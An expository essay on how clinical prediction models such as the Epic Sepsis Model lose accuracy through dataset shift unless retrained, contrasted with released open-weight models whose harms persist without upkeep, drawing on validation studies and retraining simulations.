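# How the benefits of AI systems decay while harms from released ones persist

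## How a deployed model loses value and why a released one cannot be recalled

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that developers fit to past data and then use on new data. How long it stays useful depends on the task. A hospital might use a model to estimate, from blood tests and vital signs, which patients will soon become seriously ill. Because developers fitted the model to earlier patients' records, its estimates get worse over the following years as the hospital buys new testing machines, admits older patients and adopts better treatments. To keep the model useful, the hospital has to retrain it on recent records, perhaps once a year, and check each new version before doctors rely on it. By contrast, if a developer posts an image-generating model online for anyone to download, a saved copy produces equally good pictures five years later,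 even if the developer has since deleted the original or gone out of business.

Patients are worse off when the retraining stops, but a person who uses the picture generator to forge intimate photographs of other people can continue after its maker stops work. Such cases suggest that the benefits of AI systems decay unless someone pays to maintain them, while the harms of released systems persist without maintenance. If so, anyone who judges a release by its benefits and harms on release day will rate it too highly.

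### Why predictions go stale

Distribution shift, usually called dataset shift in medicine, is a difference between the data developers trained a model on and the data it receives in use. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues sort its causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Many of these changes are mundane. For example, a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, changes what a detectable result means. Payers reimburse sepsis differently from other causes of death, and recorded diagnoses of sepsis have risen as a result.

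If X is a model's inputs and Y is the outcome it predicts, their joint distribution can be factored in two ways: P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y), where P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines each kind of shift by which factor changes.

Sometimes the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. A hospital might train a model on elderly patients and use it on younger ones, under the same diagnostic rules. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) describes the same kind of shift in payments, when shoppers' habits change with the seasons but fraudsters' methods do not. In other cases the outcome rate, P(Y), changes. A disease that was rare in the training data becomes common in an outbreak, though sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. Concept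 drift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, two patients with identical test results, seen a few years apart, get different diagnoses because a new clinical guideline came out in between.

The terminology for drift is not settled. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) surveys the terms in use and formally defines concept drift as any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. The narrower sense, a change in how outputs depend on inputs, is more useful for following a model's decline, because a change in the inputs alone can leave its accuracy intact.

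Fraudsters, spammers and malware authors react to the deployed model, unlike an influenza season, which arrives whether or not a hospital has installed a predictor. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes how an attacker submits trial cases, as any customer could, notes which ones the model accepts, and uses those as templates for a larger batch of attacks. The resulting adversarial drift affects only the malicious cases, depends on which model is deployed, and is aimed at evading that model. Retraining on the new attacks helps until the attackers have probed the new version. In the worst case, they imitate legitimate customers so closely that no model retrained on the existing inputs can tell the two apart, and the defender has to collect new kinds of data.

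A model can also cause drift by succeeding. Suppose it predicts that a patient with sepsis will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and doctors prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone. When someone later compares predictions with outcomes, the prediction looks like a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a victim of its own success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may get worse after deployment because the deployment did some good. A falling accuracy score is therefore sometimes only weak evidence of lost benefit.

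### Ranking patients and getting the probabilities right

Accuracy has two parts, discrimination and calibration, which can fail separately. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who will have the outcome above people who will not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If every patient who fell ill is paired with every patient who did not, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the ill patient had the higher predicted risk. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed rates. For example, about a fifth of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should fall ill.

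In an invented example, a model scores ten patients in its launch year. Five years later, after a better treatment has arrived, it gives ten new patients the same ten scores.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Launch year | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | ill | ill |
| B | 80% | ill | well |
| C | 70% | ill | ill |
| D | 60% | well | well |
| E | 40% | ill | well |
| F | 20% | well | well |
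| G | 15% | well | well |
| H | 12% | well | well |
| I | 8% | well | well |
| J | 5% | well | well |

The predicted risks add up to 4.0 expected cases, and four patients fall ill in the launch year, so the total is right. The model also ranks patients well. It correctly orders 23 of the 24 possible pairs of one ill and one well patient, for an AUROC of 0.96. Five years later, the model still predicts four cases, but only two patients fall ill. The AUROC is 0.94 (15 of 16 pairs), so anyone who watched only that figure would miss the change. If the hospital gives an unpleasant treatment to everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, two of the four people it treats would have stayed well without it, compared with one in the launch year.

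This failure is easy to repair, because halving every predicted risk corrects the total without changing the ranking. The opposite failure is harder to repair. A model that gave all ten launch-year patients a risk of 40% would match the observed rate exactly, but it would have an AUROC of 0.5 and be useless for deciding whom to treat. Rescaling can't fix this, because every patient would still have the same predicted risk.

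Calibration tends to deteriorate first for a mathematical reason. The AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed among patients with and without the condition. If only the outcome rate changes, the AUROC stays the same, but nearly every predicted probability becomes wrong. Guan and colleagues imagine moving a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. By Bayes' rule, the odds of sepsis for a patient with any given score rise by a factor of 2.25. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% then has an actual risk of 20%, and one with a predicted risk of 50% has an actual risk of 69%.

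Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, also find that, in practice, calibration is usually more fragile than discrimination across places and years. One example is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. They write that every prediction model has an "expiration date", usually implicit. Discrimination can also decline. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the AUROC of a model without retraining fell from 0.852 to 0.799 between 2019 and 2024, while its calibration error nearly quadrupled.

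### What it takes to keep a model current

Upkeep is the monitoring, relabelling, retraining and revalidation that maintain a deployed system's performance. In *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) explain that retraining involves several steps besides the training itself. Somebody must work out what kind of drift has occurred, collect and label representative new cases, and then validate the result, partly to check for catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old cases as it adapts to new ones. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* sets out a protocol for a laboratory tool that detects antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The protocol requires retraining every six months, and immediately if performance misses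 a preset target. The new version goes into service only if it ranks recent samples at least as well as the old one.

Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, give a rare account of the labour involved in monitoring a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. Four people took monthly turns to check it every Monday and Thursday. A check took five to ten minutes when nothing was wrong, but the team had spent six months building the software for it. They had also planned a system for collecting true outcomes, but other work took priority. Without those outcomes they could not measure accuracy directly, so they watched for odd shifts in the inputs and predictions. This caught one fault: troponin results seemed to be dwindling because the laboratory had adopted a new code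 for the test. Linking the new code to the old input fixed the problem without retraining.

Most hospitals have done less. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) write in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that maintenance has long relied by default on complaints from users. They want hospitals to combine four approaches: designing models that resist drift, planning for known changes such as software updates, monitoring performance automatically, and, as a last resort, acting on complaints. All of this takes clinicians, data scientists and IT staff away from other work.

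### Why a copied file needs nothing from its maker

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases irreversible. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take a file down, which deters many casual users but doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. A developer can publish a safer version of an open-weight model but cannot make anybody install it, and a person who wants the unsafe behaviour has reason to keep the old one.

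The old copy still works in year five because running it is arithmetic on numbers that do not change. The hospital model's numbers do not change either, but the population of patients it makes predictions about does. A forged picture does not predict a future outcome, so it cannot get one wrong, and the user can check it by looking at it, without labelled data.

A released model can still become less effective over time. Ong and colleagues point out that new programming libraries and graphics processors can alter how an old model behaves, so somebody may have to preserve an old software environment or adapt the file to a new one. Any user can do this, though, and one person's fix can work for everyone with a copy. Language models also become outdated because their information stops at the date of their training data, a problem Guan and colleagues call knowledge staleness. And a tool that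 still runs may no longer do much damage if its targets have improved their defences.

Continued harm from a released model does not show how much of that harm the release caused. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Once equally capable tools are free to download from several places, the marginal risk of one more may be close to zero, even if people continue to do harm with all of them. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can still add up to a large increase in total risk.

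### Decay rates and half-lives

The simplest way to quantify these losses is to assume exponential decay, in which a benefit or harm loses the same proportion of its remaining value each year. If the starting value is V and the decay rate is r, the value after t years is V × e^(−rt). The half-life, the time the value takes to halve, is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r.

Suppose that a hospital alert prevents deaths at a rate of 40 a year when it goes live, that nobody maintains it, and that its benefit has a half-life of two years. The rate is down to 20 a year after two years, 10 after four and 5 after six. The decay rate is 0.693 / 2, or about 35% a year, compounded continuously. (Over any full year the loss comes to 29%, because the 35% applies to a remainder that is shrinking all the time.)

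Measured half-lives are scarce, but *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) comes close to providing one. The researchers trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on Reddit posts from different periods and measured how well each version predicted the next word in text from a later period. They then estimated how much text from that later period would have given the same accuracy. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of old posts were as useful for training as 50 megabytes of current ones. This half-life is for training data and provides little direct evidence about the benefit of a deployed product. In their analysis, the proportional loss also grows with the size of the dataset, so no discount that depends on time alone will fit.

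Real decay may also come in steps. Bayram and colleagues distinguish sudden drift from gradual and incremental drift, and from recurring drift, in which an old pattern returns and presumably restores some of the lost accuracy. The University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off a sepsis alert in April 2020, when Covid-19 changed what a fever was likely to mean. No one could have predicted that from a smooth curve fitted to earlier years. A half-life can still describe the average of many such systems. If each of a hundred models runs the same constant risk of outright failure, at a rate of 35% a year, about half will still be working after two years and the rest will have failed completely. The half-life may therefore be badly misleading for any single model.

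### Four questions for each case

For any system, useful or harmful, it helps to ask what decays, how fast, and whether smoothly or in jumps. A model's accuracy, its benefit to patients and the harm people do with it can all change separately. It also helps to ask who pays to stop the decay and who can switch the system off. A hospital has to find the money in a budget with many other claims on it, while hobbyists or criminals may keep a downloaded model going for free. At Michigan, a hospital committee could switch the system off, and a provider can do the same with a model it hosts, but nobody can switch off a model once thousands of people have copied the file.

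These questions matter because the hospital model and the picture generator are not a very fair comparison. The hospital model makes predictions, so its value depends on the present state of the world, while the picture generator's value mostly does not. Other examples could easily show a benefit lasting and a harm fading. A clinic can download an open-weight model to draft its notes and use it for years without help from the developer, and a criminal's method for getting past one bank's fraud filter may be worthless once the bank replaces the filter. Perhaps persistence depends more on the kind of task and who holds a copy than on whether the use is good or bad.

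The claim that benefits decay while harms persist is therefore a hypothesis, but it can be tested against cases. It implies that benefits should fall wherever maintenance stops, and that harms from released models should continue without any effort by the models' makers. A benefit that lasts for years without maintenance would count against it, and so would a released tool that stops doing damage because its targets have learned to defend themselves.

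## A hospital alert for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors often miss them. The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial program meant to detect sepsis sooner. Epic Systems, whose software keeps the medical records of more than half of US patients, released the first version in 2018 and a second in 2022. Hundreds of hospitals use one or the other, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

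The sepsis alert is a weak example of a benefit that decayed. The strongest evidence against its first version is that it performed poorly when it was new, so it had little benefit to lose. Some evidence does point to decay. One hospital switched the alerts off soon after Covid-19 arrived, and a replica that researchers trained on old records did little better than chance on records from a decade later.

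### What the model does

The first version draws on more than 40 kinds of information in a patient's record. *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) sorts them into demographics, vital signs, recent laboratory results, diagnoses of chronic illness, medication orders, and any drains, airways or wounds. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. A penalty during training keeps the weights small so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in the data. Epic set the weights using records from three healthcare organisations and used them for every customer.

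The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. When a patient's score reaches the threshold, a message prompts staff to consider treating for sepsis. A nurse might then examine the patient, and a doctor might order a blood culture or start antibiotics. Staff who think the alert is false can often mute it for some hours.

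An alert helps only if it arrives before the staff suspect sepsis and is right often enough that they keep reading the messages. The first version's alerts could come too late because antibiotics were among its inputs. When a doctor ordered antibiotics for a suspected infection, the patient's score rose, which could trigger an alert about the infection the doctor already suspected.

### Weak from the start

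Researchers at Michigan published the best-known test of the model in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight of them to find one case.

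Much of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from differences in how sepsis was defined and when it was taken to begin. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model built on such data in effect predicts that a doctor is about to notice sepsis. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but he thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

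Epic disputed the findings, objecting that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients (quoted in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The choice of threshold can't explain the AUROC, which doesn't depend on it, and at a higher threshold the model would have missed even more cases. Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That is a real benefit if staff would have acted on the alerts, but the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in all, or about 38 for each of those 183.

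A later study at the same hospital suggests that even 0.63 overstated the model's performance. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to the patient's discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded predictions made after staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, staff had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

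Part of this fall occurs because hospitals know little about a patient early in a stay. The researchers built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost more, probably because some of its accuracy came from orders that showed what the doctors already suspected.

Sepsis may also have been hard for the model to predict at Michigan. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a University of Michigan comparison of several hospitals, reports that the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

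None of these results is evidence of decay. The Michigan data begin in the year Epic released the model, so its poor score there can't result from years of use. Later scores don't show a clear decline either. When the four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues changed to the second version, they left the first running silently. Between 2023 and 2025, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, depending on the health system.

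Those figures look better than the 0.63 of 2018–2019, but the researchers used a different definition of sepsis, which can change the result considerably. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on one set of patients using three standard definitions and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Anyone comparing published scores from different years could easily mistake a change of definition for drift, or miss real drift that such a change hides.

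### The surge in alerts during Covid-19

The first sign of change came in the spring of 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems before and after each admitted its first Covid-19 patient. Three weeks before, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, then reached 23% two weeks later.

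The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts, in hospitals where the remaining patients were on average much sicker.

At Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, co-written by the chair of the committee that made the decision, attributes the false alarms to concept drift, a change in what a fever indicated.

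However, the 24-hospital study did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, even though the number of alerts differed greatly. Both accounts may be partly right. If a new disease raises nearly everyone's score, a fixed threshold of 6 will flag far more people, even if the sickest patients still score highest.

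The distinction may not have mattered much to the staff. The hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment for a patient with a virus. The benefit stopped within a month, when the hospital switched the alerts off, but Michigan had resumed using the first version for alerts before it adopted the second in late 2024.

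### A replica that fell almost to chance

*AI Gone Astray*, a collaboration between researchers at MIT and the news outlet STAT, tested how the performance of sepsis models changes over time. Because Epic's code is secret, Yang and colleagues built their own models from the kinds of inputs Epic had disclosed, using records of about 50,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They trained each model on patients from 2008–2010, then tested it without retraining on other patients from those years and on all patients from three later periods. The models used the previous 24 hours of data to predict sepsis six hours ahead.

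They tried a logistic regression, the type of model Epic used, and a recurrent neural network, which processes the patient's measurements hour by hour and can pick up more complicated patterns. They also built models that used only age and six vital signs, the inputs to a rival product from the company Dascena. The table gives the average AUROC over three runs.

| Model trained on 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
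|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic's inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic's inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Neural network, age and vital signs | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

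The performance of the neural network with all of Epic's inputs barely changed for several years, and then the network lost almost all its ability to rank patients. The researchers traced most of this loss to October 2015, when the hospital switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the codes US hospitals use to record diagnoses. A model trained on the old codes couldn't use the new ones, so every later patient appeared to have no chronic illnesses. When the researchers retrained the network without the codes, its AUROC in the last period was 0.671 instead of 0.525.

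The codes added almost nothing to the network's accuracy. When the researchers mixed patients from all years in training and testing, it scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. Yet the codes had made the model fragile, and a developer who tested it in the usual way, on a random sample of the same records, would have had no warning.

The second cause was a change in medical practice. Staff took fewer microbiology samples during a patient's first ten hours in intensive care. Swabs of all kinds fell by more than half, and screening for MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%. The study's definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered both antibiotics and a microbiological sample. Later sampling therefore delayed the recorded onset, which the model was supposed to predict, even if the disease began no later than before. The average recorded onset moved from 9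 to 12 hours after admission. Clinicians told the researchers that the hospital had acquired or partnered with several others, which had changed its mix of patients and perhaps its routines.

The fall from 0.729 to 0.525 is weak evidence about Epic's product. The researchers say that their results do not directly reflect the commercial model's performance, and that a hospital might have retrained its model in the meantime. Their data also come from the intensive care units of a single hospital. More importantly, that fall was measured on a neural network, while Epic's first version was a logistic regression. The logistic replica fell much less, from 0.706 to 0.626, and it fell by about as much without the diagnosis codes. For the kind of model Epic sold, the change of codes therefore explains almost none of the decline, and shifts in patients and practice are the likelier cause.

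The milder figure is also closer to what others have found. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examined a different sepsis model, also trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. Among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its earlier performance implied. A hospital would want to fix this decline, but the model would still be of some use.

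### How a useful alert can spoil its own data

Retraining on recent records, the obvious remedy for such drift, can go wrong when staff have acted on the model's alerts. Suppose that 1,000 patients a year arrive with a certain combination of symptoms, and that 300 of them will develop sepsis without early treatment. The model correctly gives each patient a risk of 30%. The hospital sends an alert for any risk above 20%, so staff treat all 1,000 early and prevent 200 of the 300 cases. The year's records then contain 100 cases among these 1,000 patients.

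A developer who retrains the model on those records gets a new version that puts the risk at 10%. It sends no alerts for these patients, staff stop treating them early, and the next year 300 fall ill. The usual checks would not prevent this, because the new version is better calibrated than the old one on the most recent records. Its 10% estimate matches how often such patients fall ill when an alert brings them early treatment. The hospital needs to know how often they would fall ill without the alert, and its records no longer contain that information.

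ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* describes an attempt to estimate the size of the problem. In a simulation published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, researchers used data from 130,000 critical-care admissions to model what happens when hospitals act on predictions of death or acute kidney injury. A model for predicting deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. (Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged.)

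In the simulation, one model could also make another less accurate. When a hospital used a model to predict kidney injury and then developed one to predict deaths, the second model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because the first had already changed which patients died. When the hospital introduced both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These results depend on assumptions about how staff respond and how well treatment works, and the ranges are too wide to rely on any single figure. The researchers recommend that hospitals record how and when a prediction influenced a decision. Few of the maintenance routines that hospitals have described include this, and it adds to the cost of upkeep.

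With sepsis, the bias can also run in the opposite direction. Several definitions count a patient as septic only if a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with mild organ trouble, the records may then show a case of sepsis that the model correctly predicted. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility in their 2026 study. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. Running both versions silently would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals relied on the alerts and would not turn them off.

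The weights of Epic's first version were fixed, which was a drawback but protected it from bad retraining. The second version is more exposed because hospitals can tune it on their own past records, some of which may come from years when the first version was sending alerts.

### A better second version that many hospitals have not adopted

The second version replaces the single weighted sum with a large collection of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. It is clearly more accurate than the first version, which it beat at every site and threshold in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Its AUROC there was between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 encounters. It also seems to depend less on the doctors' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. Under the sepsis definition used in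 its training, the AUROC held up when they counted only predictions made before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate test.

False alarms remain a serious problem. In the four health systems, at thresholds where the second version caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case within the next 12 hours.

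Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the usual way of scoring these models overstates their accuracy. It uses only each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis tend to go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. At three hospitals in the Boston area, the version without local tuning had an AUROC of 0.86 by this method. When the researchers instead tested, hour by hour, how well it predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as tired staff might well want to, lowered the AUROC to 0.53.

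A review by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, found that the sepsis model performed less well overall. It pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients, and the average AUROC for sepsis was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. That seems fair, because the review's search for studies ended in August 2025 and the large tests of the second version came out in 2026.

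It is much less certain whether either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that one does. After a hospital introduced alerts from the first version, the odds of dying from sepsis there fell by 44%. But the study compared the periods before and after the change and identified cases through billing codes. A hospital that looks harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, so the death rate among recorded cases will fall even if no additional patient survives. Kamran and colleagues cite other research which found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when a hospital used the model. Without a firm estimate of the initial benefit, nobody can calculate its half-life.

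The second version also takes hospitals more work to set up than the first did. Before switching it on, the Massachusetts group matched the model's inputs to its own records, trained it on about 250,000 past encounters and ran it silently for months. Alert thresholds do not transfer between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. This extra work may be one reason adoption has been slow. By August 2025, almost three years after the release, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first. For patients at the latter, the model has not improved, although its maker offers a better one.

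It is too early to say how well the second version will perform over time. Dutta and colleagues looked for drift week by week and found none, but they followed the model for less than six months. In the Boston replica, the worst losses came only after several years with almost no change.

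## Hospital risk models followed for years, with and without retraining

Hospitals seldom leave a model unchanged for a decade and record how it performs, but researchers can get a similar result from old records. They train a model on the earliest patients, run it on later ones in order, and compare its predictions with what happened. They also run a copy that they retrain at set intervals on the same patients, to measure how much retraining improves accuracy. Doctors didn't see these predictions when treating the patients, so the predictions couldn't affect the records the way live sepsis alerts can. For the same reason, this method can't show whether a model would have helped anyone.

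In most of these replays, the models continued to rank patients well for years while their predicted probabilities moved away from the true rates.

### Ten retraining schedules at a children's hospital

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* uses records of 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia. About a fifth of the visits ended in admission. The model estimates each child's chance of admission from what the triage nurse knows on arrival, including the urgency category, the main complaint and the child's recent visits. The sum of these chances forecasts how many beds the day's patients will need.

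The researchers trained the model on records from mid-2018 to mid-2019, then ran it through the next five years on ten schedules. The table shows seven of them. The bed error is the average gap between forecast and actual admissions. There were about 38 admissions a day.

| Retraining | Average AUROC | Average daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Every month | 0.844 | 2.7 |
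| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.7 |
| Every year | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.9 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining and needed a quarter of the computing. The error in bed forecasts grew at longer intervals, though not smoothly, perhaps because some schedules happened to retrain at better moments. The version retrained every three years ranked children as well as the weekly version, but its bed forecasts had more than twice the error.

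The Brier score is the average squared gap between each predicted probability and the outcome (1 for admission, 0 for discharge), so a lower score is better. The weekly version scored 0.113 and the untouched one 0.123. Giving every child the same 20% chance of admission would score about 0.16, so the untouched model had lost about a fifth of the weekly version's advantage over that crude guess.

The calibration intercept shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall. Zero is ideal, and a positive value means the model underestimates the chance of admission. The intercept was 0.034 for the weekly version and 0.321 for the untouched model. The units are log odds, so 0.321 means the real odds of admission were about 38% higher than predicted. If the error were the same for every child, a child with a predicted chance of 20% would have had a real chance of about 26%.

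The model that wasn't retrained got worse mostly after January 2022, when Covid-19 began to spread widely in Western Australia. The mix of patients had changed little until then, but from that point the model increasingly underestimated admissions. By 2024 its forecasts were out by 10.6 beds a day, compared with 1.8 for the version retrained weekly. But even the weekly version was out by five beds a day in the third quarter of 2021, when the number of daily visits varied most.

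This model is unusually easy to maintain. The hospital soon knows whether it admitted each child, so it gets the correct labels without extra work, and a full retraining takes about five minutes on four powerful graphics processors. By contrast, a team that predicts deaths within a year has to wait a year for its labels.

### Better ranking, worse forecasts

Some of the same researchers ran a similar replay at a general hospital in Perth. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years. Without retraining, its AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 it had scored on its training data. Retraining raised the average to about 0.89, so going six years without it made little difference to how well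 the model ranked patients by risk.

The bed forecasts suffered much more. The untouched model was out by an average of 7.4 beds a day, at a hospital that admitted about 62 emergency patients a day. The error was 4.0 beds with retraining every six months and 4.5 with retraining every three months, a difference small enough to be chance. (These figures are not comparable with those from the children's hospital. The error on the training data was only 0.04 beds, which suggests that this measure lets overestimates on some days cancel underestimates on others.)

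Even the retrained versions became less accurate at forecasting bed needs over the years, although their ranking improved. Williams and colleagues point out that each retraining used all the records since 2016, so the newest patients made up only a small part of the data. A hospital can therefore retrain on schedule and still have a model based mostly on earlier records.

### What a four-month half-life measures

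In 2017, researchers at a US teaching hospital estimated that the relevance of its data on clinical orders (doctors' instructions for tests, drugs and other care) halves in about four months. Like the seven-year half-life of Reddit posts, this figure describes training data rather than a finished model. The researchers had built a system that suggests orders for newly admitted patients, much as an online shop suggests products, and used records from 2009 to 2012 to predict doctors' orders in 2013.

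One month of records from 2012 gave better predictions than all the records from 2009, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.88. Using all four years was no better than using 2012 alone, unless the researchers gave older records less weight. Of the weightings they tried, halving a record's weight about every four months worked well.

This half-life describes how much weight to give an old record when newer ones are available, not how fast a finished model loses its value. In 2013, the system trained on 2009 records had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.91 for the system trained on the recent month. Measured by how far each score was above chance (0.5), the older system kept more than 90% of its value, whereas halving every four months would have left less than 1%. It also predicted orders better than the standard lists written by the hospital's experts, which scored 0.81.

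Models that predict death can stay accurate even longer. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026) used records from 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong to train the same type of model on each single year from 2008 to 2017, then tested every version on patients from 2018. The version trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, the one trained on 2017 data had 0.878, and the best, trained on 2013 data, had 0.881. A ten-year delay lowered the AUROC by about 0.03, and some of that drop may be due to a smaller training set, because the 2008 records begin in April.

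The inputs probably explain much of this stability. Across the full dataset, the most informative inputs were age, level of consciousness and urine output, whose meaning changes little over decades. The Boston sepsis replica whose accuracy fell almost to chance had relied on diagnosis codes, which the hospital replaced.

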